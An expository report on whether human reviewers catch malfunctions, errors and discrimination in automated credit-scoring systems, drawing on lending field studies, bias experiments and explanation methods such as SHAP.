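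Later work supports the fall in effort more clearly than the fall in accuracy. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people tried less hard when the AI was confident, but the loss was too small to cancel the benefit of better information. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters while a mock AI model drew boxes around the letters it detected. As the model became more accurate, people performed better overall but more often accepted boxes drawn around the wrong letter. Similarly, a better credit model could improve a bank's lending overall while leaving its staff less prepared for a malfunction.

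Experience is no guarantee against this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites studies that observed complacency in both experts and novices.

Paying people to stay alert gets more expensive as faults become rarer. Suppose carefully checking a file takes effort that a reviewer values at €2, and always finds any fault. If the bank pays only for caught faults, it must offer at least €67 per catch when 3% of files are faulty (2 ÷ 0.03), and €667 when 0.3% are. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this kind of problem the "human-AI contracting paradox", according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder*. Organisations may respond by accepting occasional failures or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

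### Late feedback and no feedback

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study learned within seconds whether each of their first 12 decisions was right. Loan officers wait months to see whether a borrower defaults, and they never find out whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

When an analyst overrides the model's refusals, some of those loans will default and the analyst will have to answer for them. But if an analyst refuses too many people, no file will ever prove it. Reviewers who want to avoid blame could therefore learn to accept the model's refusals, including the faulty ones.

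Even when a loan's outcome is known, it is only weak evidence of whether the model was working. Laux and Ruschemeier see a related legal difficulty in proving that automation bias affected a decision when nobody can establish what the right decision would have been.

Feedback about faults could be much faster than feedback about defaults. Anyone with both documents could have determined the same day whether Commonwealth Bank's calculator had replaced a customer's declared rent with $0. If a bank plants a file with that kind of fault, it can tell the analyst immediately whether they caught it.

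### From one odd file to a stopped system

An adviser who gets a wrong refusal reversed has helped one customer, but the model will make the same mistake with the next. To detect the malfunction, someone has to realise that the wrong refusals have a common cause.

Suppose ten analysts split the 1,000 recommendations from the earlier example. Each sees three faulty files, challenges about two of them, and wrongly challenges about ten sound ones. To any one analyst, two odd results among a dozen challenges look routine. If the analysts record their reasons and one person reads all 115, the 18 that mention severance payments will stand out.

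Reviewers don't need to be very good for this to work. If they had only a 10% chance of challenging each of the 30 faulty files, there would be a 96% chance that they would challenge at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). This assumes the chances are independent, which is plausible when the fault is visible in the file and the reviewers differ in how carefully they look. If the fault leaves no trace in the file, they will all miss it for the same reason, and adding reviewers won't help.

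Someone must then have the power to stop or correct the system. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that simply including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, often because the oversight is poorly implemented or the human lacks control over the system. A German front-desk adviser can request a second review of a refusal but can't switch off the traffic light. People with that power can also know about a fault and still fail to fix it. Wells Fargo had known about the fault in its mortgage tool for more than four years when it discovered that its correction had failed.

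## How often loan officers correct the system's mistakes in practice

Loan officers often overrule credit models, and on average they seem to improve the result slightly. At one Chinese lender with unusually detailed records, 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024 went to people the model had recommended refusing. The officers' changes raised the estimated profit on the average loan but lowered it on about 43% of loans. Other field studies also found that staff can improve on a model's decisions, mostly when they have information the model lacks or when the reasons for its recommendation look wrong.

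The models in these studies were working as designed, as far as anyone knew. The studies therefore show how well loan officers correct wrong predictions, but give only indirect evidence about whether they would notice a malfunction.

Overriding an accurate model's recommendations can easily add more mistakes than it fixes. If a model is right about 90 of every 100 applicants, an officer who overrides ten recommendations at random will on average fix one mistake and introduce nine. If all mistakes cost the same, an override helps only where the model is more likely to be wrong than right. In lending, however, a default usually costs more than refusing a borrower who would have repaid. A bank that breaks even at a 10% risk of default gains from overturning refusals only if more than 90% of those borrowers repay.

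### A Chinese lender's 18,490 loans

The most detailed figures come from Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, who studied a company in Zhejiang province that lends to small business owners. Officers made all the lending decisions until 2020, and an automated system made them all from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back, partly because a 24% cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers enough to cover its losses. It also wanted to reach more small businesses, whose prospects are harder to judge from data.

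The company's AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly chosen officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application. The officer makes the final decision and has to write down the reasons. The officer therefore has far more information and authority than a German front-desk adviser.

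The 24 officers in the study offered more generous terms than the model recommended. They approved an average of CNY 161,846, compared with the model's CNY 126,947, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay. The company said they rarely refused anyone the model had approved.

The 61% is a share of approved loans. The share of the model's refusals that officers overturned is unknown, because Chinese privacy law bars the company from keeping data on applicants it turned down.

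Chen and colleagues estimate that the average loan earned CNY 13,153 on the officers' terms and would have earned CNY 12,109 on the model's. When they weight every loan equally, the officers' changes add an average of 0.2% of the amount lent, or about CNY 209 on a loan of CNY 100,000. But on the worst 1% of loans, the changes cost the company at least 23.6% of the amount lent, while on the best 1% they gained at least 11.4%.

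The gain depends heavily on how the researchers estimated what would have happened if the officers had followed the model. In one of their examples, the model recommended a credit limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew CNY 100,000, and the company made CNY 5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much under the model's lower limit, for a profit of CNY 3,491, so they credit the officer with the difference of CNY 2,442.

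But the model's limit was high enough to cover everything this borrower drew. If the borrower had taken the full CNY 100,000 at the model's higher rate, the company would have made about CNY 6,982, so the officer's more generous terms would have cost it about CNY 1,049. The researchers defend their assumption by noting that the amounts people drew rose almost in step with their limits. This gives the assumption some support, but officers may also give higher limits to people who plan to borrow more. When the researchers instead assumed that people would draw the same amount regardless of the limit, up to the model's maximum, most of their results weakened.

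The study also can't show whether the model's refusals were mistakes. About 16% of the borrowers were more than ten days late with a payment at some point, but the company almost always got its principal back. It pursued late payers through visits, lawsuits and calls to their relatives, and China has no personal bankruptcy. So an officer there who lends to the wrong person costs the company relatively little. The same habit of overturning refusals could ruin a lender that loses most of a loan when the borrower defaults.

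### What the officers knew, and what got in their way

Officers did better when they used soft information, meaning facts and impressions that are hard to put in a database. Chen and colleagues found such information in the officers' written reasons. One officer explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. Others noted that a borrower's children were willing to help repay. The officer's contribution per CNY 100,000 lent was CNY 460 higher where the officer recorded family support of this kind, and CNY 440 higher where the officer explained a lawsuit or an unusual movement of cash.

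Personal ties had a larger effect in the opposite direction. When the officer and the borrower came from the same province, the officer contributed CNY 998 less per CNY 100,000, a difference nearly five times the average gain. Officers also contributed less when they had approved fewer loans that day than was usual for that time of day. The company encouraged officers to compete by showing everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

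Officers also added less during the two busiest hours of the day and around public holidays, which Chen and colleagues attribute to mental fatigue. The effects were modest, at CNY 233 and CNY 385 per CNY 100,000. Rushed officers may also have less time to ask questions, and the data can't separate this from fatigue. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018), an earlier study of an American credit union, similarly found that using soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy.

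The evidence on algorithm aversion is weaker. One officer said that "we have better judgement than the model", but the researchers did not measure each officer's attitude. They inferred aversion from two situations, one of which was when the borrower already had loans elsewhere. Existing loans make a case complicated and, the researchers argue, give the model an advantage that officers should respect. The officers' contribution fell by CNY 1,465 per CNY 100,000 in these cases, the largest effect in the study. This drop could mean that officers stubbornly ignored good advice, or just that they find such cases hard.

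The second sign of aversion was an officer asking for documents the model had already processed, such as a business licence or bank statements. This lowered the officer's contribution by CNY 481, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other factors. Asking for the documents again probably wastes time when the model works, but it's what a reviewer should do if the model has misread them. A reviewer who had caught Commonwealth Bank's error this way would have been counted as averse to the algorithm.

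### The change in incentives in July 2024

Until mid-2024, the Chinese company paid its officers a salary and a bonus, with no explicit reward for the quality of their loans. From 1 July, it evaluated them equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of the loans they had approved over the previous 12 months.

The table shows how much each circumstance raised or lowered an officer's contribution, in CNY per CNY 100,000 lent. An asterisk marks figures that could easily be due to chance.

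| Circumstance | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted the borrower's business prospects | +22* | +466 |
| Officer noted family support | +204* | +787 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1,569 | −306* |
| Application prepared in a remote area | −884 | −203* |
| Officer behind in approvals that day | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | −1,324 | −1,718 |
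| Officer asked for documents the model had processed | −353 | −737 |
| Approval at a peak hour | −1* | −603 |
| Approval around a holiday | −221* | −846 |

Once defaults counted against them, officers seem to have made better use of what they learned from borrowers, and favouritism did much less harm. But officers did worse in complicated cases and at busy times. Chen and colleagues suggest that when officers' pay depended more on the outcome, they relied less on the model and found the decisions more tiring.

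The new policy may not have caused all of this. Every officer came under it at once, so there was no comparison group. Around the same time, the company separated the loan department from the department that recruits borrowers, which could have reduced favouritism by itself. When the researchers collected the data, they also left out loans that borrowers were still repaying, which probably removed more of the later loans than the earlier ones.

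Rewarding repayment can also change what reviewers want to know. In a lending experiment, Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that participants whose bonuses depended on repayment sought out the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. A bank that rewards low default rates might therefore have staff who focus on the score and are less curious about how the system produced it. The Chinese company's policy rewarded approvals and repayment, so an officer who spent an afternoon investigating why the model kept refusing bakers would have fallen behind in the results shown on the large screen.

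### Overrides prompted by contradictory reasons

An officer who can't meet the applicant may still find clues in the algorithm's rationale. Wang, Zhang and Lu tested this in *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators saw either limited or rich information about the applicant, with or without the algorithm's rationale. Decisions that people and the algorithm made together were better than those either made alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four combinations.

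The evaluators did best when they disagreed with the algorithm because its recommendation seemed to contradict the factors it listed. Suppose the algorithm recommends refusing an applicant but lists the main factors as a steady income, few debts and no missed payments in three years. Those are reasons to lend, so either the algorithm has weighed them strangely or something else is driving the result. An evaluator who sees only the recommendation cannot notice this mismatch.

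Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explained in an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its errors. Showing the rationale made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree, without making them disagree much more often. In signal detection terms, this looks like a gain in sensitivity and not just a lower threshold for disagreeing. According to Lu, the evaluators wrongly refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

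Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often. Suppose an algorithm makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases, and an evaluator overrides the 10 cases with the most contradictory reasons. If 6 of those are mistakes, the evaluator fixes 6 recommendations and spoils 4 good ones, for a net gain of 2. An evaluator who overrides 30 cases might fix 8 mistakes but would spoil 22 good recommendations.

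Wang, Zhang and Lu also found that differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not improve their joint decisions. Banks that try to improve oversight by hiring people who assess applications differently from the algorithm will get more objections, but not necessarily to the algorithm's mistakes.

In *1+1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran an experiment at a large Asian microloan company, varying how much information evaluators had about each applicant and whether they saw the machine's explanations. Evaluators with only extensive information or only explanations did not improve on the machine's decisions. Those with both significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone.

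Lu and Zhang suggest that the combination helped, though neither part did alone, because it made people think again. An explanation could draw an evaluator's attention to an unfamiliar feature of the case, and the evaluator could then connect it with something they had overlooked in the file. This requires a file with enough information to make such connections. Gaps between the sexes also shrank.

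Checking the system's stated reasons for contradictions could also expose some malfunctions. For example, it could expose the rule that ignored a severance payment, if the screen showed "no income" as the reason for the refusal. This check might well have missed the Equifax error, because the usual reasons for a lower score could still have looked consistent.

### When more discretion helps and when it hurts

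Officers at the Chinese company always had discretion, so we can't tell from its records what would have happened without it. An earlier experiment, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), varied discretion at random. The researchers worked with an American platform that scores business customers for suppliers who deliver goods before they are paid. The platform's neural network produces a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave half of the 428 suppliers a slider to raise or lower the limit to reflect their "expertise and private information".

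Among suppliers given a slider to adjust the recommended credit limits, departures from those limits grew 18% more than among suppliers without one. The suppliers with the slider raised some customers' limits and cut others', and the increases were larger on average than the cuts. Their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers. Because the slider was assigned at random, this is good evidence that discretion can help.

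The improvement came entirely from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other customers, the slider made no detectable difference to credit risk. When competition for a customer was strong, suppliers with the slider had riskier credit but also more sales. They may have accepted the risk on purpose, so an override that looks like a mistake in the repayment records can still be a sound business decision. The results may not apply to bank loans. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

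Other research is less favourable to people. According to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*, Jansen, Shams and Nguyen's *Rise of the Machines* compared automated with human decisions on car loans in a randomised experiment covering 2 million applications in 40 states. Chen and colleagues report that the machine did better because the human underwriters set prices too low in order to win business and were worse at handling the figures in complex cases. Since the machine replaced the underwriter in this comparison, the result does not contradict the finding that an officer with extra information can improve on a machine's recommendation.

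*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) found a similar weakness at a small-business lender in China, where a machine-learning model used hard data much better than loan officers did. The officers could handle only a few of the useful figures and concentrated on striking ones, such as a large jump in cash flow. They treated these as red flags and used them to decide where to ask more questions. This is an efficient way to use half an hour with a borrower, and it suggests that officers would notice an income of zero but probably not living expenses that were 20% too low.

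### Showing loan specialists less

The problem is partly how people use a score, and hiding some of the score's detail can help. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications. Participants earned $0.10 for each correct decision, judged by whether the borrower had repaid on time. Some saw no AI advice, and some saw the AI's score as a probability. The rest saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on their group.

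The specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 6 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI and 4 points more accurate than those who saw the exact score. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score. Seeing the exact score improved accuracy by only about 2 points over having no AI, even though it gave specialists more information than the yes-or-no version.

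Less information can lead to a better decision. Suppose a specialist reads an application and thinks the chance of repayment is 40%, while the AI estimates 55%. The specialist gives the AI's estimate too little weight, moves only a third of the way towards it, to 45%, and denies the loan. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50%, the specialist might assume a typical score from that range, say 75%. A third of the way from 40% to 75% is about 52%, so the specialist approves the loan. The vaguer signal pushes people who underuse the AI towards the decision they would have made if they had given it proper weight.

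The best group's gain of 4 points closed 40% of the gap between people who saw the exact score and an ideal decision-maker, leaving about 6 points. The application in this experiment contained nothing useful that the AI had missed, so the specialists would have done better still by always following the AI. The Chinese officers, who could meet the borrower, had useful information to add. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that lenders' staff will have less of this advantage as AI systems take in more data.

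Specialists differed a lot in how they used the advice. Those with less experience did worse without AI but improved more with it. Men improved nearly four times as much as women because they were more willing to rely on the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold for each person from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points.

Coarser signals might make a malfunction harder to notice, though. If a fault raises an applicant's score from 55% to 95%, a specialist who sees the number may wonder why someone with two missed payments looks almost perfect, but one who sees only "above 50%" gets the same message at either score. The display that gets the best results from a working model can therefore hide evidence of a malfunction, a risk the experiment could not measure because its AI was working. German banks that show their advisers a traffic light instead of the score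 have made a similar tradeoff.

### A real fault, at a child-abuse hotline

The closest test of reviewers facing a malfunctioning scoring system comes from child welfare. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A statistical tool gave staff a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made it miscalculate some of them. The researchers could later compare the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

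Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is encouraging because the staff were professionals doing their normal work, and nobody had planted the fault.

Reviewers who override wrong recommendations more often than right ones don't necessarily recognise a fault. Suppose a child-welfare screener never looks at the score and reaches the right decision 75% of the time. The screener will contradict 75% of the wrong recommendations and only 25% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.35. By that measure, the screener looks quite good at detecting errors. The child gets the same decision whether the screener spotted the error or ignored the tool, but a screener who didn't suspect an error won't report the malfunction.

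Some experts seem to largely ignore the algorithm's score. In a randomised field experiment in college admissions, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*) found that arbitrary variation in an algorithm's predictions made little difference to experts' decisions. Such experts would limit the harm from a faulty score but would benefit little from a sound one.

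Loan officers may find it harder to repeat the hotline's result. A screener has the caller's own account of what happened to the child, which doesn't pass through the tool. Many bank employees see only what the bank's systems show them, so if those systems import the wrong income, the file and the score will both be wrong. Officers who spend half an hour talking to the borrower, and analysts who can compare the application with the original documents, are in a position more like the screener's.

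Even at the Chinese company, officers would probably correct wrongful refusals more often than wrongful approvals. If the model began refusing good applicants, the officers might well approve many of them. But they already overturn so many refusals that the company might not notice a few hundred more, and might never learn that its model had broken. If the model began approving people who couldn't afford to repay, as Commonwealth Bank's calculator did, the officers would be a weaker safeguard because they hardly ever turn down someone the model has approved.

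## Whether reviewers notice discriminatory recommendations

Suppose an analyst handles 20 loan applications in a month, 10 from women and 10 from men. The model recommends approving 3 of the women and 4 of the men, so the women's approval rate is 75% of the men's (0.30 ÷ 0.40). Approving one more woman would have made the rates equal, even though the gap looks like discrimination.

A standard test divides the gap between the two rates by the gap that chance alone would typically produce. The overall approval rate is 35%, so the typical chance gap is √(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/10 + 1/10)), or about 0.21. The actual gap is 0.10, so the ratio, z, is about 0.5. Even if the model were equally likely to approve women and men, women would have the lower approval rate in about four months out of ten. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the same rates would give z ≈ 4.7, which chance would almost never produce.

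An analyst who reads 300 files a year would need almost seven years to see 2,000 of them. An analyst who kept a careful tally might become suspicious sooner, since 175 applicants of each sex are enough for the gap to approach statistical significance (z of about 2). But German risk analysts mostly see the yellow cases, so their tally would leave out most of the applicants whom the system clearly accepts or refuses. Even a gap too large to be explained by chance could reflect real differences in income or debt, which a bank can check only by testing the whole loan book.

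A reviewer looking at a single file cannot compare the applicant with a similar one of the other sex. The reviewer can still spot direct bias if the screen shows that the model used a protected characteristic such as gender, but cannot spot proxy bias, where the model used something correlated with that characteristic. Spotting direct bias is also not enough, because the reviewer then has to object to it.

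### Bank staff who knew the system could discriminate

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested how professionals respond to direct bias. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 705 banking and 706 human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals chose between real applicants, 528 members of the public from the same two countries.

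For the hiring task, applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. For the lending task, they said how many points they would return if a banker lent them 100, worth €4.30, and an investment turned these into 300. They could return any amount or nothing, and the average was 108 points. The task therefore measured willingness to repay, whereas many real borrowers default because they run out of money.

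The researchers trained models on these results. The discriminatory version, which they also called "generic", used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The fair version left out gender and nationality. They had first tried to keep both characteristics and correct for the two biases, but they could not control both biases at once. Leaving out gender and nationality lowered the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

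Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender or nationality. About a third of the professionals decided alone, and the rest got advice from one of the two systems. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. In one example from the discriminatory system, being male earned a plus and being female a minus.

The researchers also told participants which kind of system they had. They warned those with the discriminatory system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told the others that relying on theirs would ensure they didn't discriminate. Participants had to pass comprehension questions, which screened out 558 of the 1,512 people who started the banking version. The experiment therefore tested what people did once they knew about the bias, not whether they could discover it.

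### Equal reliance on both systems

The researchers measured reliance by comparing each choice with the difference between the two applicants' overall grades. A participant who fully relied on the system would always choose the applicant with the higher grade. Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one.

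Participants relied equally on the two systems, but this doesn't prove that they accepted the discrimination, since both systems could often recommend the same applicant. The discriminatory system's nationality grades did influence participants, and they chose fewer Italians than participants without AI did, so they weren't just following the system on income and ignoring it on nationality.

The effect on gender bias is less clear. Participants without AI favoured women, and the fair system removed this bias. According to the full report, the discriminatory system also reduced this bias, and among male participants it produced a bias against women. A shorter paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes a reversal among participants as a whole. These estimates combine the hiring and lending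 tasks.

In the results for lending alone, bankers without AI showed no discrimination by gender, nationality or age, and gave more weight to income. The table shows how many points borrowers repaid on a loan of 100. This repayment determined the bankers' pay.

| Advice | Borrowers the bankers chose | Borrowers the system recommended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – |
| Fair system | 107.2 | 114.9 |
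| Discriminatory system | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Neither system helped the bankers choose better borrowers, because the bankers so often ignored the advice. They would have earned the most by following the discriminatory system. That advantage might shrink with new applicants, because the researchers had trained the models on the same people the bankers were judging. Still, real bank staff could face the same situation, in which the most profitable advice is discriminatory.

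Bankers also rated the two systems as about equally fair. The estimated difference was 0.03 points, while individual ratings typically varied by about 0.9. Perhaps the bankers forgot the warning, or thought it acceptable for a system to use gender if it helps to predict repayment. These ratings are a poor guide to behaviour, though, because participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

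### Participants' own preferences

Before making their choices, participants said which applicants they preferred. Across both tasks, 51% preferred men and 60% preferred Germans. These preferences influenced their choices whether they had the fair system, the discriminatory system or no AI. German participants remained biased against Italians even with the fair system. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode fair advice partly to suit their own preferences. Since participants ignored so much advice of every kind, it might be more accurate to say that fair advice did little to displace their existing preferences.

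The researchers also tested whether fair advice could make discrimination worse by letting prejudiced employers apply their prejudice more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and an employer will hire a woman only if she is at least 2 points better. An accurate system reports 7 and 6, so the employer hires the man. Without the system, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment found no sign of this effect, as participants' preferences mattered about as much with AI as without it.

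Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why people might knowingly follow a discriminatory system. Interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. One German participant said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most didn't know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. Reviewers may not see discrimination as a fault if they think it follows the bank's policy.

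Seven of the interviewees later joined workshops, including one for four Italian finance professionals. The finance group wanted feedback on how decisions had turned out, and said they would trust the AI more if they saw its advice proved right. Participants in the study also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. The interviewees and workshop members were volunteers, so their views may not be typical.

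One interviewee had noticed that being unmarried or living in social housing could immediately lower an applicant's score. Features like these could act as proxies for protected characteristics. Experts at a separate workshop asked whether leaving out protected characteristics guarantees fairness. It doesn't, and even the study's fair system could have carried some gender bias through income if the women in its data earned less than the men.

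### Bias carried by a university

People find proxy bias harder to notice than direct bias, even when they can see how much each feature counted. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 Americans recruited online to predict whether people would repay small loans on time. The loans came from Prosper, a lending website, but the researchers invented a gender for each borrower and made the women more likely to have paid late. They trained models on these data to make the models biased against women.

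Each participant judged ten borrowers after being shown the model's prediction for each one. In every set of ten, the model predicted that 2 of the 5 women and 3 of the 5 men would repay on time. Some participants saw the borrower's gender, while others saw a university instead, which could be a women's college. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the borrower.

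More people recognised that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender, but the chart made no significant difference to how fair they thought the model was when it showed a university. One participant agreed with a prediction of late payment because the borrower "didn't go to a good college", but the real reason for the low mark was that it was a women's college.

Recognising the bias did not lead to fairer decisions. Both versions of the chart led participants to predict repayment for fewer women, while their predictions for men hardly changed. The charts may have made the model's bias seem reasonable. Participants' accuracy also rose, because women in the researchers' data were more likely to pay late. A bank that judges its reviewers by accuracy alone could therefore reward them for copying a biased model.

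Participants' decisions were still fairer than the model's alone, with or without the charts. But a reviewer who occasionally disagrees with the model can make the final decisions less biased without noticing the model's bias.

### Green and Chen's loan experiments

Earlier experiments suggest that people are also poor judges of how well a model is working. In March 2019, for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked 732 lay people to each estimate the risk of default on 40 real loans. Seeing a model's estimates improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the model. Each person saw a different set of loans, so the model's accuracy varied from person to person. Participants' ratings of its accuracy were either unrelated to its actual accuracy or higher when it had done worse.

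This is less damning than it sounds. Most participants never learned which borrowers had defaulted, so they had little basis for a rating.

The loan data included no race or gender, so the researchers could test for bias only in a parallel task about criminal defendants. The model for that task did not use race, but participants knew each defendant's race. When the model's risk estimate was higher than people's unaided estimates, participants gave it about as much weight as their own judgment for Black defendants and hardly any for white defendants. Reviewers can thus introduce racial bias by choosing when to rely on a race-blind model, but the study does not show whether loan officers do the same.

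*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports a later experiment with 2,140 lay people that separated their estimates of risk from their willingness to accept it. One task involved government loans for home improvements, which are meant to support low-income applicants as well as avoid defaults. Risk scores improved the accuracy of predictions but also made participants more cautious. Someone who would have lent at a perceived risk of 20% without the scores might refuse at the same perceived risk after seeing them. This shift reduced the aid granted by 8.3%.

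A reviewer who becomes more cautious with everyone can still harm one group more than another. If low-income applicants tend to have higher risk estimates, more of them will fail the stricter standard. No single file would show that the score had changed how the reviewer weighed the risk.

### Showing reviewers the group figures

Reviewers who are not shown approval rates for each group may have no way to notice proxy bias. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study were not shown these rates either, but that is a weak defence of them, because the researchers had told them that the system used gender and nationality.

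After participants had judged ten borrowers, Goyal and colleagues told them that the model had predicted repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. They also explained the 80% rule, under which US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' rates as evidence of adverse impact. Participants then judged ten more borrowers.

These figures did not significantly change the opinions or decisions of people without the charts. Some participants in the university version also learned which universities were associated with women. They became more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer.

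The figures helped more when people also had the charts. In the university version, participants predicted repayment for more women, and the ratio between women and men improved. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point among those who also learned which universities were associated with women. However, their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had seen neither charts nor figures, so the figures seem mostly to have undone the harm caused by the charts.

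Participants had some reason to be unimpressed, because the difference between 2 of 5 women and 3 of 5 men gives a z of only about 0.6, which is far from statistically significant. The researchers knew the model was biased because they had made it so, but participants could not have established this from ten borrowers. Figures from thousands of loans might be more persuasive, though they would probably not sway the participant who said, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

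A reviewer who accepts the figures must still decide which refusals to reverse. The reviewer can't tell which women the model wrongly refused just from knowing that it refuses too many, especially when seeing one application at a time. The figures may be more useful to someone who can correct the model.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's study, recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The kind of data matters, because in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, participants who were told after each prediction whether the borrower had defaulted predicted defaults less accurately than those who saw the model's estimate without feedback. Many of those given feedback began predicting a risk of 0% or 100%,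 as if each loan's outcome were certain in advance.

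## Whether explanations help people find the system's errors

An explanation of why a credit model refused someone can help a reviewer notice that the model used wrong data, but it can also make a bad rule look reasonable. Experiments have found both effects, and in the largest experiment the harm outweighed the benefit. The findings also matter for refused applicants, who may have a legal right to an explanation and may be the only people who check it.

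### Four explanations of one refusal

A bank with a 10% cut-off refuses the 12% applicant from the earlier example. Suppose the model uses only three facts about this person: they have one debt collection account (a company passed an unpaid debt to a collector), their income is above average, and they use their credit card fairly heavily.

Feature attribution divides the estimate among these facts. It starts from the average risk of all applicants, here 8%. The debt collection account adds 5 percentage points, the income subtracts 2 and the card use adds 1, which gives 12%. The reviewer usually sees the contributions as a bar chart.

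The best-known version, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The software gives the model the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each fact changes the estimate. Suppose the model estimates 8% with none of the facts, 14% with only the debt collection, 7% with only the income, and 11% with both. The debt collection adds 6 points when it comes before the income (14 − 8) and 4 when it comes after (11 − 7), so its contribution is 5. The income lowers the estimate by 1 point when it comes before the debt collection (7 − 8) and by 3 when it comes after (11 − 14), so its contribution is −2. The card use adds 1 point in any order. Most models can't run with facts missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other applicants.

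A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. For this applicant, the explanation might be that the estimate would have been 6% without the debt collection account. Subtracting the chart's 5 points gives 7% instead, because SHAP compares the applicant with all applicants, including some who also have debt collections, while the counterfactual uses someone who has none.

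Another method is to show similar past cases. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used the three most similar applicants in the model's training data and labelled each with the model's own prediction. A reviewer might see three people with one debt collection each, all of whom the model would also refuse. A faulty model has probably made the same mistake about all of them. A bank could instead show whether they repaid, but only for people it had lent to.

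A decision rule states a condition and a result, such as refusing anyone with a debt collection account in the past 24 months. A simple decision tree may work exactly like this. For more complex models, software looks for a rule that usually gives the same result as the model. Cau and Spano set a target of 95% agreement, so the model could give a different result for about one in 20 applicants who fit a rule.

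### A wrong record and a wrong weight

Suppose the debt collection account belongs to someone else with the same name. All four explanations point the reviewer to that record. An analyst who opens the credit bureau's report may find a different date of birth on the account, remove it and run the model again. The estimate falls to 6% and the bank lends. With the explanation, the analyst didn't have to check every fact in the file. But an analyst who looks only at the chart will just see a good reason to refuse the loan.

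Now suppose the record is correct but the model gives it too much weight. The applicant forgot a €40 phone bill when moving house and paid it as soon as the collector called. People with records like this default only slightly more often than others, so the debt should add 1 point and the estimate should be 8%. The chart still shows 5 points. Most people would expect an unpaid debt to count against a borrower, so the refusal looks sensible. The chart shows the weight the model used, but a reviewer would need the repayment records of many similar borrowers to find out what the weight should have been.

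Facts that the model leaves out are even harder to notice. If the model doesn't use savings, a chart of its inputs won't show them, and the reviewer has to think of them unprompted.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

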